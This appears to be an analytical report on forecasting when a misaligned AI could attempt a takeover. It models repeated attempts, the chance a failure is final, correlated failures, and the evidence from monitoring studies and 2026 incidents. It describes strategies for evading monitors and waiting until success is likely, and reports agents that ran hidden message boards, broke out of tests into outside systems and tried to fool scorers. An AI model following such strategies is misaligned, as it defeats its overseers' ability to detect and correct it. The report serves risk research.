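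In *AI 2027*, AI becomes superintelligent in December 2027 but doesn't kill humanity until 2030. Eli Lifland explained on AXRP that the AI loses very little by waiting. The main danger is that humans decide to take back control, which the AI knows is extremely unlikely. It also wants to be sure that it can survive without people. Humans and then robots spend 2028 and 2029 building factories and power plants, until the AI could run everything alone. Lifland dismissed the argument that the AI would lose a few galaxies a year by delaying, because that is such a small fraction of what it could eventually reach. The risk of a solar flare or an asteroid seemed to him a slightly better reason to hurry.

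This reasoning fits the rule for waiting, because an AI that expects waiting to raise its chance of success from 95% to 99% can accept up to a 4% risk of losing its opportunity, and the AI in the story puts that risk lower. Lifland did admit that it is odd for the AI to be certain that humans won't regain control but unsure of its own industrial base, and he said the team hadn't thought much about the exact timing. He puts the point of no return in late 2027, so that is the date to compare with a feasibility date, rather than 2030.

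The AI in the story also stays inside its company instead of trying to escape. According to Lifland, an escaped AI would have few chips and would fall behind the AIs still running on the companies' computers. The more it spread, the more likely someone would be to notice and rally people against it. By staying, it comes to advise the most powerful people in the country and secretly shapes the next model to serve its own aims, so it loses nothing by being replaced. Lifland thinks the AI with the strongest reason to escape is one that can't influence its successor and so expects to lose either way. Such an AI would have reason to try even with a very low chance of success.

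### When many AIs face the same choice

The discussion so far has assumed one AI making one decision. Boaz Barak, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, argues that this is misleading. His main complaint in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), a response to the book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is that the book's view is too "binary". The book describes a period before an AI could kill everyone, when people can learn from their failures, and a period after, when a single failure kills everyone. Barak expects a long series of increasingly able models, working first like interns, then like senior staff, and eventually in charge of large operations. For the book to be right, all of them would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. He thinks it more likely that humanity would have had "many shots and missed them all" than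 that it would have had only one.

Barak's point about numbers is that many copies of a model will be running at once, and several companies will have models of similar ability. Even if every one of them correctly calculates whether to escape, humans will catch some of them. The only exception he allows is an AI for which detection is infinitely bad, and that AI would never try. The formula agrees, since the threshold approaches 100% as L falls without limit. Any other AI will accept some risk, and over enough attempts the risk adds up. If twenty copies each try to escape with a 90% chance of staying hidden, and their luck is independent, the chance that humans catch at least one is

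1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88.

This is more convincing for escapes than for takeover. Twenty AIs can escape one after another, and the twentieth may be the one that alerts people, but a takeover needs to succeed only once. If every AI waits for a 90% chance of success, then nine times out of ten the first attempt succeeds and nobody gets a warning, whereas if they act at 10%, the first attempt usually fails. Barak's many warnings therefore depend on AIs with low thresholds, which means AIs that are discontented, afraid of replacement or overconfident.

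A commenter on Barak's post granted that an AI with a 10% chance of success might try to take over because it expects more powerful AIs to come along later, and that this would give humans a warning shot. But the commenter argued that this wouldn't show how an AI behaves once it can take over with 95% confidence, because it has a strong incentive to turn on humans only at that point. Another reply made the same point about monitoring, arguing that people can improve their methods after each failure they observe, but can't try again if those methods fail when an AI really can take over.

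The best reply, I think, has to do with shared aims.

Suppose the copies and their successors all want the same thing and don't care which of them achieves it. A copy then loses nothing by being replaced, which removes the main reason to act early. If humans caught one copy, all the others would be at risk, so every copy does best to wait. If AIs learn to hide their intentions reliably long before they can take over, humans can study only the ones too weak to hide them, and those may differ from later ones in the ways that matter.

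Barak accepts that models might have an affinity for one another and that researchers need to study this. He finds it unlikely that a model would care only about takeover and identify so closely with future models that it would lie in wait for them. His doubt is more plausible for models from rival companies than for copies of a single model, which start out with identical aims. A forecaster who expects early failures to give a warning should say which AIs would attempt a takeover early, and why their failures wouldn't teach the others to wait.

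## Deciding what a failed attempt costs the AI

The trend in task length gives the chance that a single attempt succeeds, but Q covers every attempt the AI gets. A formula relates the two using d, the chance that a failure prevents any further attempts.

The derivation below and the figures calculated from it are this report's own. The derivation is for forecasters who start from an overall chance Q rather than from the odds at which an AI would choose to try.

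### The formula for repeated attempts

Suppose that every attempt has the same chance p of success, whatever happened before, and that every failure has the same chance d of being final. An attempt can then end in three ways:

- It succeeds, with probability p.
- It fails and humans stop the AI for good, with probability (1 − p)d.
- It fails and the AI can try again, with probability (1 − p)(1 − d).

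An AI that can try again is back where it started, so its chance of eventual success is once more Q. Adding up the two routes to success gives

Q = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)Q.

Collecting the terms in Q on the left gives

Q × [1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)] = p.

The bracket multiplies out to p + (1 − p)d, so

Q = p / (p + (1 − p)d).

The denominator is the probability that an attempt ends in either success or a failure that the AI does not survive. Q is therefore the share of these decisive attempts that succeed.

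The formula is easier to use with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Since 1 − Q equals (1 − p)d / (p + (1 − p)d), dividing Q by 1 − Q and rearranging gives

p / (1 − p) = d × Q / (1 − Q).

Let p be the AI's chance of success on one attempt, Q its chance of eventual success, and d the chance that a failure is final. The odds that the AI needs on one attempt are d times the odds that it needs overall. If every failure is final, d = 1 and p equals Q. As d approaches 0, Q approaches 1 for any p above zero, because an AI that can try again after every failure will eventually succeed.

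An overall 90% chance of success means odds of nine to one. If half of all failures are final, the AI needs only half those odds on each attempt, or 4.5 to one, which is an 82% chance.

| Chance that a failure is final (d) | p needed for Q = 10% | p needed for Q = 50% | p needed for Q = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 33% | 82% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 9% | 47% |
| 0.01 | 0.1% | 1% | 8% |

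For a forecaster who requires 90%, it makes little difference whether humans would stop the AI after every failure or every second one, but a large difference whether they would stop it after one failure in ten or one in a hundred. Few people could say with confidence which of those last two rates is closer to the truth.

The value of d is the chance that humans notice a failure multiplied by the chance that their response then ends all further attempts. If humans notice 80% of failures and half of their responses end further attempts, d is 0.4. Estimating the two chances separately helps because they depend on different evidence, about monitoring for the first and about shutdowns for the second.

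The case for setting d at 1 is that an open bid for power would be unlike any earlier AI incident. People who had put up with years of misbehaving chatbots might still shut down every copy of a model that had tried to overthrow them. One captured copy would also expose the rest, since they share the same aims and methods. But d = 1 requires humans to notice every failure and always respond adequately. One country that kept a similar model running, or one forgotten copy on a rented server, would be enough to bring d below 1. Setting d at 1 is also the least cautious choice for anyone preparing defences, because it gives the latest date for any given Q.

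### When attempts run out

The formula allows an unlimited number of attempts, which no AI would have. Let r be the chance that an attempt ends in a failure the AI survives, (1 − p)(1 − d). With at most n attempts, the overall chance is

Qₙ = Q × (1 − rⁿ).

Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success (p), and each failure has a 10% chance of ending the AI's chances for good (d). The probability that the AI fails an attempt but can try again (r) is then 0.81. With unlimited attempts, its chance of eventually succeeding is 53%, compared with 46% for ten attempts and 25% for three. Allowing more than ten adds little, because there is an 88% chance that the AI has won or lost for good by then.

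The limit on attempts matters far more when d is low. In the table, if only one failure in a hundred is final, an AI with an 8% chance of success per attempt has a 90% chance overall. That AI would need eleven attempts on average. Its chance would be only 56% with ten attempts, and it would need thirty to reach 85%.

If each attempt were a month-long plan carried out at human speed, thirty of them would take two and a half years. The AI might work much faster than a person, but parts of a takeover plan, such as winning people's trust, could be hard to speed up. Its developer might also replace it long before the thirtieth attempt. A forecaster who relies on a very small p should therefore say how many attempts the AI would make and how long they would take. Otherwise, readers may think the AI could win quickly on the forecast date, when it could actually only begin a campaign lasting years.

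The AI could save time by having several copies try at once. Humans would also be less able to stop it, because the other attempts might be over before they reacted to the first failure. But simultaneous attempts could interfere with each other, and together they would be easier to detect.

### When humans learn from a failure

A constant p suits unobserved failures, but after a recoverable one the next attempt starts with worse odds.

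Suppose humans never stop the AI for good, but each failure they notice halves its chance of success on the next attempt. An AI that starts with a 10% chance then has 5% on its second attempt, 2.5% on its third and so on. However many attempts it makes, the chance that at least one succeeds levels off at about 19%. If nobody noticed the failures, each attempt would keep its 10% chance, so the chance of at least one success would reach 65% after ten attempts and approach certainty with more.

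Halving the chance of success after each failure is only an illustration. If each failure reduced the next attempt's chance by a fifth, the AI would eventually succeed 40% of the time, and if the reduction were a tenth, 64% of the time. Assuming that failures are recoverable therefore isn't enough to determine a forecast date. The date also depends on how much humans learn from each failure, which can range from nothing, as if the failure had gone unobserved, to so much that the next attempt is hopeless and the failure was in effect fatal.

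Strong learning also delays the feasibility date nearly as much as a permanent shutdown would. An AI whose chance of success halves after each failure needs about a 76% chance on its first attempt to reach 90% overall. It would need 90% if any failure shut it down permanently, but only a few per cent if nobody noticed its failures.

How much humans learn depends partly on how long they have. *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) considers AI agents that escape one after another without coordinating. If the second escape comes six months after the first, humans may have regained full control by then, but if it comes within a few days, they have to deal with both at once. Carlsmith adds that one AI's attempt could help the next, either because it causes enough disorder to make the world easier to attack or because other AIs might join in, expecting to share in a victory.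 A failed attempt that humans notice could therefore make the next one more likely to succeed.

The AI may also learn from a failed attempt, and later models will be more capable. If three attempts have success chances of 10%, 15% and 22.5%, the chance that at least one succeeds is 41%, compared with 27% if the chance stays at 10%. Whether failures help or hurt the AI on balance depends on which side improves faster.

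The assumption that failures go unobserved is most plausible for the early steps of a plan. An AI might look for a password, find that it doesn't have access and drop the idea, and the logs would show something much like an ordinary error. It could probe in this way many times. Moving large sums of money, recruiting people or disabling a military's communications is much harder to pass off as a malfunction. Retrying without consequences therefore helps the AI with the early steps but not with the later ones, where most failures would be visible. Averaging d over the whole plan obscures this difference. If nine in ten failures happen in the early steps, where they are hard to notice, d can be very low even though almost every failure near the end is final.

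### Whether early failures teach enough

People who work on AI risk disagree about whether humans will learn from failed takeover attempts. Their debate is mostly about whether developers can make AI safe, but it also bears on how much a failed attempt would delay the next one. The debate's terms need some care, because an AI's failure is a success for the humans who stop it.

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) popularised the idea that humans have to get AI alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they face an AI that could kill them if they got it wrong. Carlsmith accepts that nobody learns from an existential failure, but points out that this is true of every existential risk, including the tiny chance that a small experiment near a supervolcano sets off an eruption. The danger depends on how likely failure is, and people can reduce that likelihood beforehand by studying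 weaker systems, and perhaps by catching AIs attempting a takeover and learning from that. The moon landing worked the first time because engineers had practised in similar enough but less dangerous settings.

In a 2026 essay, *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky replies that practice often isn't similar enough to the real attempt. NASA tested the Mars Observer probe on the ground and had experience from earlier missions. It still lost contact with the probe in 1993, three days before the probe was due to enter orbit, probably because fuel vapours had leaked past a valve during eleven months in space. France learned from the First World War and built the Maginot Line, which would have won that war. In 1940 the German army came through the Ardennes forest faster than French planners had thought possible. France could survive losing many skirmishes, but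 it couldn't fight the invasion again with better forts.

For AI, he argues, the difference between tests and the real situation is worse because the AI can tell them apart. Researchers can only run experiments whose failure wouldn't kill everyone, so they must test AIs that can't take over. An AI that reasons correctly will know that it can't, and may behave well for that reason alone. Lending someone ten dollars doesn't reveal whether they would steal a billion. Humans can learn from every failed attempt, but a successful one matters most, and nobody would be left to apply its lessons.

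Another of his examples is the Viking 1 lander. In 1982 engineers sent it a software update to protect its battery, and the update accidentally overwrote the software that aimed its antenna. They could not send another update to fix the mistake. A failed takeover attempt might similarly damage the monitoring that people rely on to catch the next one. That would lower d, the AI's chance of being stopped, for later attempts without anyone realising.

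Several researchers answered in the comments that the essay doesn't settle how much experience with weaker AIs carries over to stronger ones. Ryan Greenblatt called this a quantitative disagreement. Sam Marks agreed that there will be critical tries but expected preparation with weaker AIs to reduce the overall risk substantially. He thinks the benefit depends on how long people have with the weaker systems, how well they use the time, and how closely those systems resemble the later ones. Yudkowsky's defenders replied that he denies only that people will learn enough from early failures.

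In the arithmetic above, Marks and Yudkowsky disagree about how much a noticed failure lowers the next attempt's chance of success. A few early failures could push the feasibility date back a long way if Marks is right, but much less if Yudkowsky is right, because the fixes would work against AIs like the ones that failed but not against a more capable one. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest when AI improves greatly over a long gap between attempts. This makes forecasting harder, because a long gap also gives humans more time to learn. His argument is weaker when a similar model tries again within months, since the old lessons should still apply.

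One commenter observed that in a war both attack and defence are one-shot, and that Germany's plan worked. An AI attempting its first takeover would also have no chance to rehearse against the real defenders. This is a reason to expect a low p on the first attempt, even from an AI that does well on tests, but it doesn't help predict what happens after a failure.

### Errors that the AI repairs along the way

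The Mars Observer mission probably survived many faults before the one that ended it. Yudkowsky makes the same distinction between recoverable and fatal failures using a start-up that sells athletic shoes. The founders can make bad prototypes and try again, but the company gets one chance because its money eventually runs out.

A forecaster has to distinguish failed attempts from errors within an attempt to avoid counting some retries twice. When an AI agent writes a faulty script, reads the error message and corrects it, the error is within an attempt. METR scores only the final result, so an agent's measured success rate already reflects such repairs. Lowering p because the AI "can fix its mistakes" would count them again. For a takeover, a sensible rule is that an attempt ends when people react or the AI abandons the plan, so any error the AI corrects before then is part of the same attempt.

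Agents' ability to repair their work varies widely. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten openly available models on 396 tasks, three times each with two set-ups, and gave partial credit for completed steps. The average score on software tasks fell from 0.90 for those that take a person up to five minutes to 0.44 for those that take two hours or more. On document processing, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Some runs ended in a "meltdown", in which an agent stops making coherent progress and starts repeating itself, contradicting what it saw earlier or inventing results. This happened in up to 19% of runs for the most capable models, which tried more ambitious strategies. Giving agents a memory of their earlier steps didn't improve any model's average score on long tasks.

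Khanal and colleagues write that "a confused agent tends to stay confused". A fresh start might therefore succeed where more time on the same run would not, which favours retries. But an agent that melts down in the middle of a takeover leaves its work half done. Any money or copies of itself that it has already hidden can let the next attempt begin further along, while a trail of erratic commands may help investigators detect that attempt before it begins.

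METR's results can't show which of these is more common, since they record only whether a run succeeded. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the results also can't reveal whether agents become more or less likely to fail as a task goes on. Finding out would take a different experiment, such as running agents repeatedly on the same task, cut off at several lengths, and planting errors to see whether the agents recover.

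### When the next attempt fails for the same reason

All the figures so far are based on the assumption that attempts are independent. But if an AI's plan depends on deceiving a monitoring system that it can't deceive, every attempt will fail for the same reason.

In *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), Tran-Truong and Le prove that if attempts share a hidden condition that affects their success, the chance of at least one success is no higher than it would be for independent attempts with the same average success rate.

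A beta-binomial model shows how large the correction might be. It gives each plan a fixed chance of success, and the forecaster knows only the average chance, p, and how much the chance varies between plans. The correlation between attempts measures this variation. It ranges from 0, where every plan has the same chance and attempts are independent, to 1, where a plan either always works or never works, so a second attempt adds nothing.

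If the chance p that a single attempt succeeds is 6.7%, ten independent attempts have a 50% chance of at least one success. With a correlation of 0.5 between attempts, that chance drops to about 18%. After one failure, the next attempt's chance of success falls to half of p, after two failures to a third, and by the tenth attempt it is 0.7%. This happens even if humans do nothing, because each failure is evidence that the plan doesn't work. Reaching 50% by repetition would take more than 16,000 attempts, and an AI that wants even odds from ten attempts needs a p of about 22%. With the same correlation, the forum post's 83% chance that at least one of ten freelance businesses gets going would drop to 39%.

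Correlation also changes the link between p, d and Q. At a correlation of exactly 0.5 and with no limit on attempts, adding up the chances of success on each attempt gives a compact formula for any d below 1:

Q = (1 − dᵖ) / (1 − d).

The table compares the p it requires for a 90% overall chance with the requirement for independent attempts.

| Chance that a failure is final (d) | p needed if attempts are independent | p needed if their correlation is 0.5 |
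|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 86% |
| 0.1 | 47% | 72% |
| 0.01 | 8% | 48% |

The less likely humans are to stop the AI, the more the forecast depends on whether attempts are independent. With d at 0.01, the AI would need a one in twelve chance of succeeding on a single attempt if attempts are independent, but nearly a one in two chance if they are not.

The best-known evidence that repeated runs resemble one another comes from METR's data. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs by one AI on one task, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. The figure would have been about 60% if runs were independent and the chance of success depended only on how long the task takes a human.

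Tasks of the same length differ in how hard they are for a given AI, but the 60% assumes they don't. If an AI finds one two-hour task easy and another impossible, its runs will all succeed on the first and all fail on the second, even if they are independent. The difference between 83% and 60% therefore reflects both variation among tasks and any direct dependence between runs. The 83% also counts successes, so it isn't the chance that a task which failed once will fail again.

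Zhao looked for direct dependence by checking whether runs launched close together agreed more often than runs launched at different times. The extra correlation was −0.04 in METR's newer data and 0.01 in its older data, and neither differs clearly from zero. But the check was weak, and would have detected a true extra correlation of 0.1 at most 13% of the time.

Which explanation is right hardly matters for a takeover forecast, because a forecaster who knows only the length of the AI's plan can't tell whether it is easy or impossible. Several failures in a row should count as evidence that the plan is impossible, even if each attempt depends partly on independent luck.

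*Unsatz* (2026), a test of scientific discovery, measures the value of a retry more directly. DeepSeek and Gemini agents solved a problem 70% of the time after an earlier success on it and 6% of the time after an earlier failure. For GPT and Claude agents, which attempted fewer problems, the rates were 85% and 30%. If all runs on a problem are alike, the difference between the two rates equals the correlation between the runs' outcomes, which is about 0.64 for the first pair and 0.55 for the second. The 0.5 in the worked example is therefore close to the correlation for at least one real set of agents.

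Retries help much more on some tasks than on others. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), which tests how quickly agents operate a computer, OpenAI's Astra model succeeded on 87.2% of single attempts, and allowing five attempts raised that only to 88.0%. It failed six of the 50 tasks on every attempt. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), a test of planning and optimisation problems, DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded on the hardest tasks about 14% of the time with one attempt and 32% of the time with three, close to the 36% expected if the attempts were independent. That group had only 34 tasks, so the match may be partly luck. Retries therefore add more when a model often fails tasks it can sometimes complete than when its few failures are mostly on tasks it never completes.

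In all of these experiments, the agents restarted the same task with no memory of the previous run, so they couldn't study a failure and try a different plan. An AI attempting a takeover would presumably remember its failures, so its attempts could be less correlated than the benchmark results. Suppose that p is 6.7%, that attempts at the same plan have a correlation of 0.5, and that separate plans are independent. Ten attempts at one plan then give an 18% chance of at least one success. Five plans tried twice each give 40%, and ten plans tried once each give 50%.

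Separate plans may be hard to find. Persuading a general and bribing an engineer are different plans, but both fail if the AI is bad at judging people. Plans that begin on the same company's computers may also have to get past the same monitoring. A forecaster who relies on varied attempts should therefore ask which abilities the plans share and which defences they all face, and count a plan as separate only if it could succeed where the others failed.

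## Evidence on whether failures are noticed and stopped

If humans notice 80% of failures and 30% of their responses end all further attempts, the chance d that a failure is final is 0.8 × 0.3 = 24%. An AI that needs a 90% chance of eventual success would then need about a 68% chance of success on each attempt, according to the formula for repeated attempts.

With these figures, better responses would raise d more than better monitoring would. If humans noticed every failure instead of 80%, d would rise only from 24% to 30%, but if their responses worked 60% of the time instead of 30%, d would double to 48%. Most of the evidence from 2026 is about whether humans notice failures, because developers can test their monitoring, but nobody has yet had to stop an AI permanently.

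### What agents could hide in early 2026

The most direct study is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and their raw chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts). They also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR asked whether the AI agents working inside these companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment, and how well such a deployment would withstand security and monitoring.

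METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but could not have made it highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that the agents could not have hidden a rogue deployment of significant scale from an active investigation, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. The chances of noticing and of stopping a large rogue deployment in early 2026 were therefore both probably high, as long as the company was looking for it and treated it as urgent. METR didn't estimate how often a company would do so.

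The agents were weakest at stealth. They could complete software projects that take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, but they were much worse at strategic judgement and at anticipating an opponent. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes one test of this. David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misaligned model. He compiled 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for subverting the company's monitoring, and Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at telling them apart.

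Rein got past the monitors with modest effort. But METR adds that the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had also been able to read his notes and brainstorming. Current models would find it much harder to get past the monitors, because they have to do most of their hard thinking in writing, where monitors can read it.

Rein thought that the monitoring could easily miss any single rogue action, but that Anthropic would catch a rogue model within days, or weeks at most, because achieving anything meaningful takes many actions. If monitors notice only 5% of suspicious actions, the chance that they notice at least one of fifty is

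1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92.

A takeover plan that requires an AI to keep power after seizing it would give monitors many chances to catch it. However, the calculation assumes that each action carries a separate risk of detection. If an AI has found a real blind spot in the monitoring, acting there fifty times is no riskier than acting once.

METR acknowledges that any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its information, and that each could redact non-public details. It also says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. Only Anthropic hosted an embedded tester. The finding covers only agents from 16 February to 16 March, and METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible in the following months.

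METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, but no second edition seems to have appeared by mid-November. Its autumn reviews covered related questions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's own account and called their review relatively lightweight. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much more non-public data but examined how much AI was speeding up research. The closest to a repeat was a pilot test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, described in CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. In that test, only an estimated 75% to 94% of agent traffic from the company's stronger models was eligible for monitoring.

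### How long discovery took

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a test of hacking skill, and OpenAI had tried to cut them off from the internet and from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a first-hand timeline that starts two months before the break-in.

On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note for other agents in a shared software store, which grew into an unauthorised message board. On 26 May, an agent reached the internet. A team at OpenAI saw both kinds of behaviour in late May. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, but the leaders who handled it didn't know about the message board or how much the agents were communicating.

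The main break-in at Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face itself found the intruder and announced on 16 July that it had detected and contained an autonomous agent, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. OpenAI received an alert on 19 July about unusual activity in its own systems. Its investigators linked that activity to Hugging Face the next day, and OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

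The date that matters most for d is when someone able to stop the AI discovers what it did. Disclosure can come much later, and it matters when other companies or governments also have to act. In May, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it to exchange messages. The public learned of this only in early September, although OpenAI seems to have known long before, according to *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026).

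| Incident in 2026 | Event | Discovery by the developer | Disclosure | Time from event to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents' message board | From 12 May | Late May by one team, but not understood until July | By 26 August | Two weeks to first sight, about ten to understanding |
| OpenAI agents and Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | August | By October | Six to eleven weeks |
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | Seven to nine days |
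| OpenAI research model reaches the internet | 20 September | About the same day | Late September | About a day or less |
| Anthropic models breach outside organisations during tests | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | At most four months |
| Google's Gemini models commit breaches during tests | May | By September | September | At most five months |

The last two delays are upper limits, because a company may have discovered an incident weeks before disclosing or confirming it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes Claude models escaping supposedly sealed tests and entering the systems of real organisations. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that the breaches affected three organisations and dated back to April. On the Australian case, The Geek's *OpenAI отключила прямой доступ к интернету для моделей на время обучения* reports that OpenAI's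 chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and admitted that the company had responded inadequately.

None of these incidents was a takeover attempt. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn more about the automated scorer so that they could fool it, according to METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted in Platformer. METR wrote in its progress report for March to June that it knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. The incidents therefore show how quickly developers notice unauthorised activity, which is only part of what a forecaster needs to know.

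A nine-day delay in learning of a failure matters much more if the AI can try again every day than if it needs a year to prepare its next attempt. Suppose it fails nine times before humans learn of any of the failures, and the 24% chance that they notice and stop it for good covers all nine. Then d is only about 3% per failure. A forecaster who multiplies the chance of noticing by the chance of stopping should check that both apply to a single attempt.

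The July incident also suggests that humans can't rely on other AIs to warn them. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*, METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Some agents refused to take part, and a few obstructed the transfer of private data. But Platformer reports that METR's search found only three to six examples of an agent briefly considering whether to tell a human about the hacking.

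OpenAI had monitors that read its models' chains of thought, but it wasn't running them on these tests. OpenAI says its late-August system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That claim deserves somewhat less weight because OpenAI had by then used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour. Still, the discovery in July seems to have been late mainly because nobody was watching, which is easier to fix than an AI that can hide from a working monitor.

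### What followed discovery

OpenAI's first response failed within days. After the outage in early July, its security team blocked a route the agents had used, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the software store, which also wiped the message board. On 8 July, the day OpenAI lists the rebuild as complete, the agents regained internet access and set up a new message board, so their earlier failure was recoverable.

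The models also tended to keep trying when they were blocked. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test, and these unsolved tasks made up 93% of those discussed on the message board during the incident. OpenAI writes that another new model often kept looking for a way around the limits of its test environment, while earlier models would stop when they reached them.

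The response after 20 July was much stronger. OpenAI quarantined the model mainly responsible and paused some of its training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's largest planned runs were still on hold in mid-August. OpenAI restarted the largest on 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. Quarantining a single model has limited effect when others can do the same things, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, had reproduced one of the exploits used against Hugging Face.

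On 20 September an OpenAI research model again reached the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes this to a configuration error, although The Geek reports that OpenAI couldn't establish the exact route. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, used teams of agents to find weaknesses in its defences, and fixed them. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause ended on 1 October, after eleven days.

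That pause is over, but some restrictions remain. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the models now train on stored copies of web pages, and that OpenAI will keep the models offline until better safeguards justify wider access. For the most severe alerts, staff must also pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. These measures should make it faster to interrupt an AI and may prevent some attempts. It is too early to tell whether they will end this kind of behaviour.

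OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still cited Astra as an example of holding a model back when the company needs more time to meet its safety standards. The shelved model still exists inside the company, which is where METR looked for possible rogue deployments.

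Governments have also stopped well short of forcing a shutdown. METR's president testified at a Senate hearing on attacks by AI agents the day before training resumed (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). The leading American developers signed a voluntary accord on outside auditors, and the Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation.

Taken literally, this record would put the chance of a final stop well below 30%. In Gruetzemacher's terms, the pauses contained an incident without neutralising its source, and OpenAI always meant to resume. But the record is weak evidence about takeover attempts, because nobody believed these agents were trying to seize power.

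### What the known incidents leave out

The table includes only incidents that someone eventually noticed, so it can't show what share of failures go unnoticed. If agents misbehave a hundred times and humans notice twenty, the public record contains twenty incidents, all of them noticed. A longer list has the same problem. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents of agents defying their users' intentions, breaking out of tests or faking results, but we can't tell from that count how many others there were.

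The delays recorded for recent incidents are also biased toward short ones. By November, the record included a September escape that took a day to discover, but it couldn't yet include one that would take four months. The one-day delay in September might therefore reflect better monitoring, this bias, or both.

Searching old records can reveal some of the missing cases. OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity since July, and The Straits Times reports that the company has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Many of these incidents may have gone unnoticed when they happened. A review can't find activity that left no trace, or that looks like ordinary work to the people and programs doing it.

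A better way to estimate the chance that an attempt is noticed is to stage a known number of attempts and count how many the monitors catch. OpenAI's exercise in September came close to this. Its agents found several ways out of their restricted environments, but the company says it found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This is encouraging, but the exercise did not produce a detection rate. Even a published rate would apply only to attempts like those the testers tried, and an AI planning a takeover would look for something they had missed.

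### Catching and fixing in EleutherAI's model

In *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, the research group EleutherAI summarises its 2026 model of how well humans can keep finding and fixing misbehaviour as AI does more of the work of building AI. The model makes a similar distinction between noticing a problem and dealing with it, though it doesn't include d or any takeover attempt.

The model divides the AI labour used to build new AI into cooperative and uncooperative work. Work is uncooperative if a sufficiently mature later audit would flag it as misbehaviour and it tends to produce more such work in later systems. Uncooperative work starts at 5% of the total. Cooperative work accidentally creates some uncooperative work, which EleutherAI calls leakage. Humans and cooperative AI build up ways to detect and fix misbehaviour, while uncooperative AI builds up ways to evade detection.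 Automation also makes misbehaviour harder to see because systems become larger and stranger.

Let s stand for the misbehaviour that developers have found and fixed, b for what they have found but not fixed, and e for what escapes observation. Then

observed share = (b + s) / (b + s + e),

fixed share = s / (b + s + e).

The fixed share equals the observed share multiplied by s / (b + s), the fraction of observed misbehaviour that developers have fixed. This has the same form as d. EleutherAI's central estimate assumes that developers initially observe half of all misbehaviour and sets s, the rate at which they fix known problems, at 1.27 for each 2.7-fold growth in AI labour. Once the stocks settle, developers will have fixed 1.27 / (1 + 1.27), or about 56%, of the misbehaviour they have observed. If they still observe half, they will have fixed about 28% of all misbehaviour.

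That is close to the 24% in the opening example, but only by coincidence. In this model, a fix is something like a filter or a round of retraining that deals with one kind of misbehaviour. It doesn't prevent all further attempts by an AI that wants power, so the 28% can't be used as a value for d.

On the central estimate, the uncooperative share rises from 5% to about 25%, well above the 10% that EleutherAI somewhat arbitrarily treats as high risk. About three times as much monitoring, or fixing known problems about six times as fast, would keep the share below 10%. Even an extremely high rate of fixing would only lower it to about 8%, because developers can't fix problems they haven't observed. Similarly, d can never be higher than the chance that a failure is noticed, however decisively humans respond.

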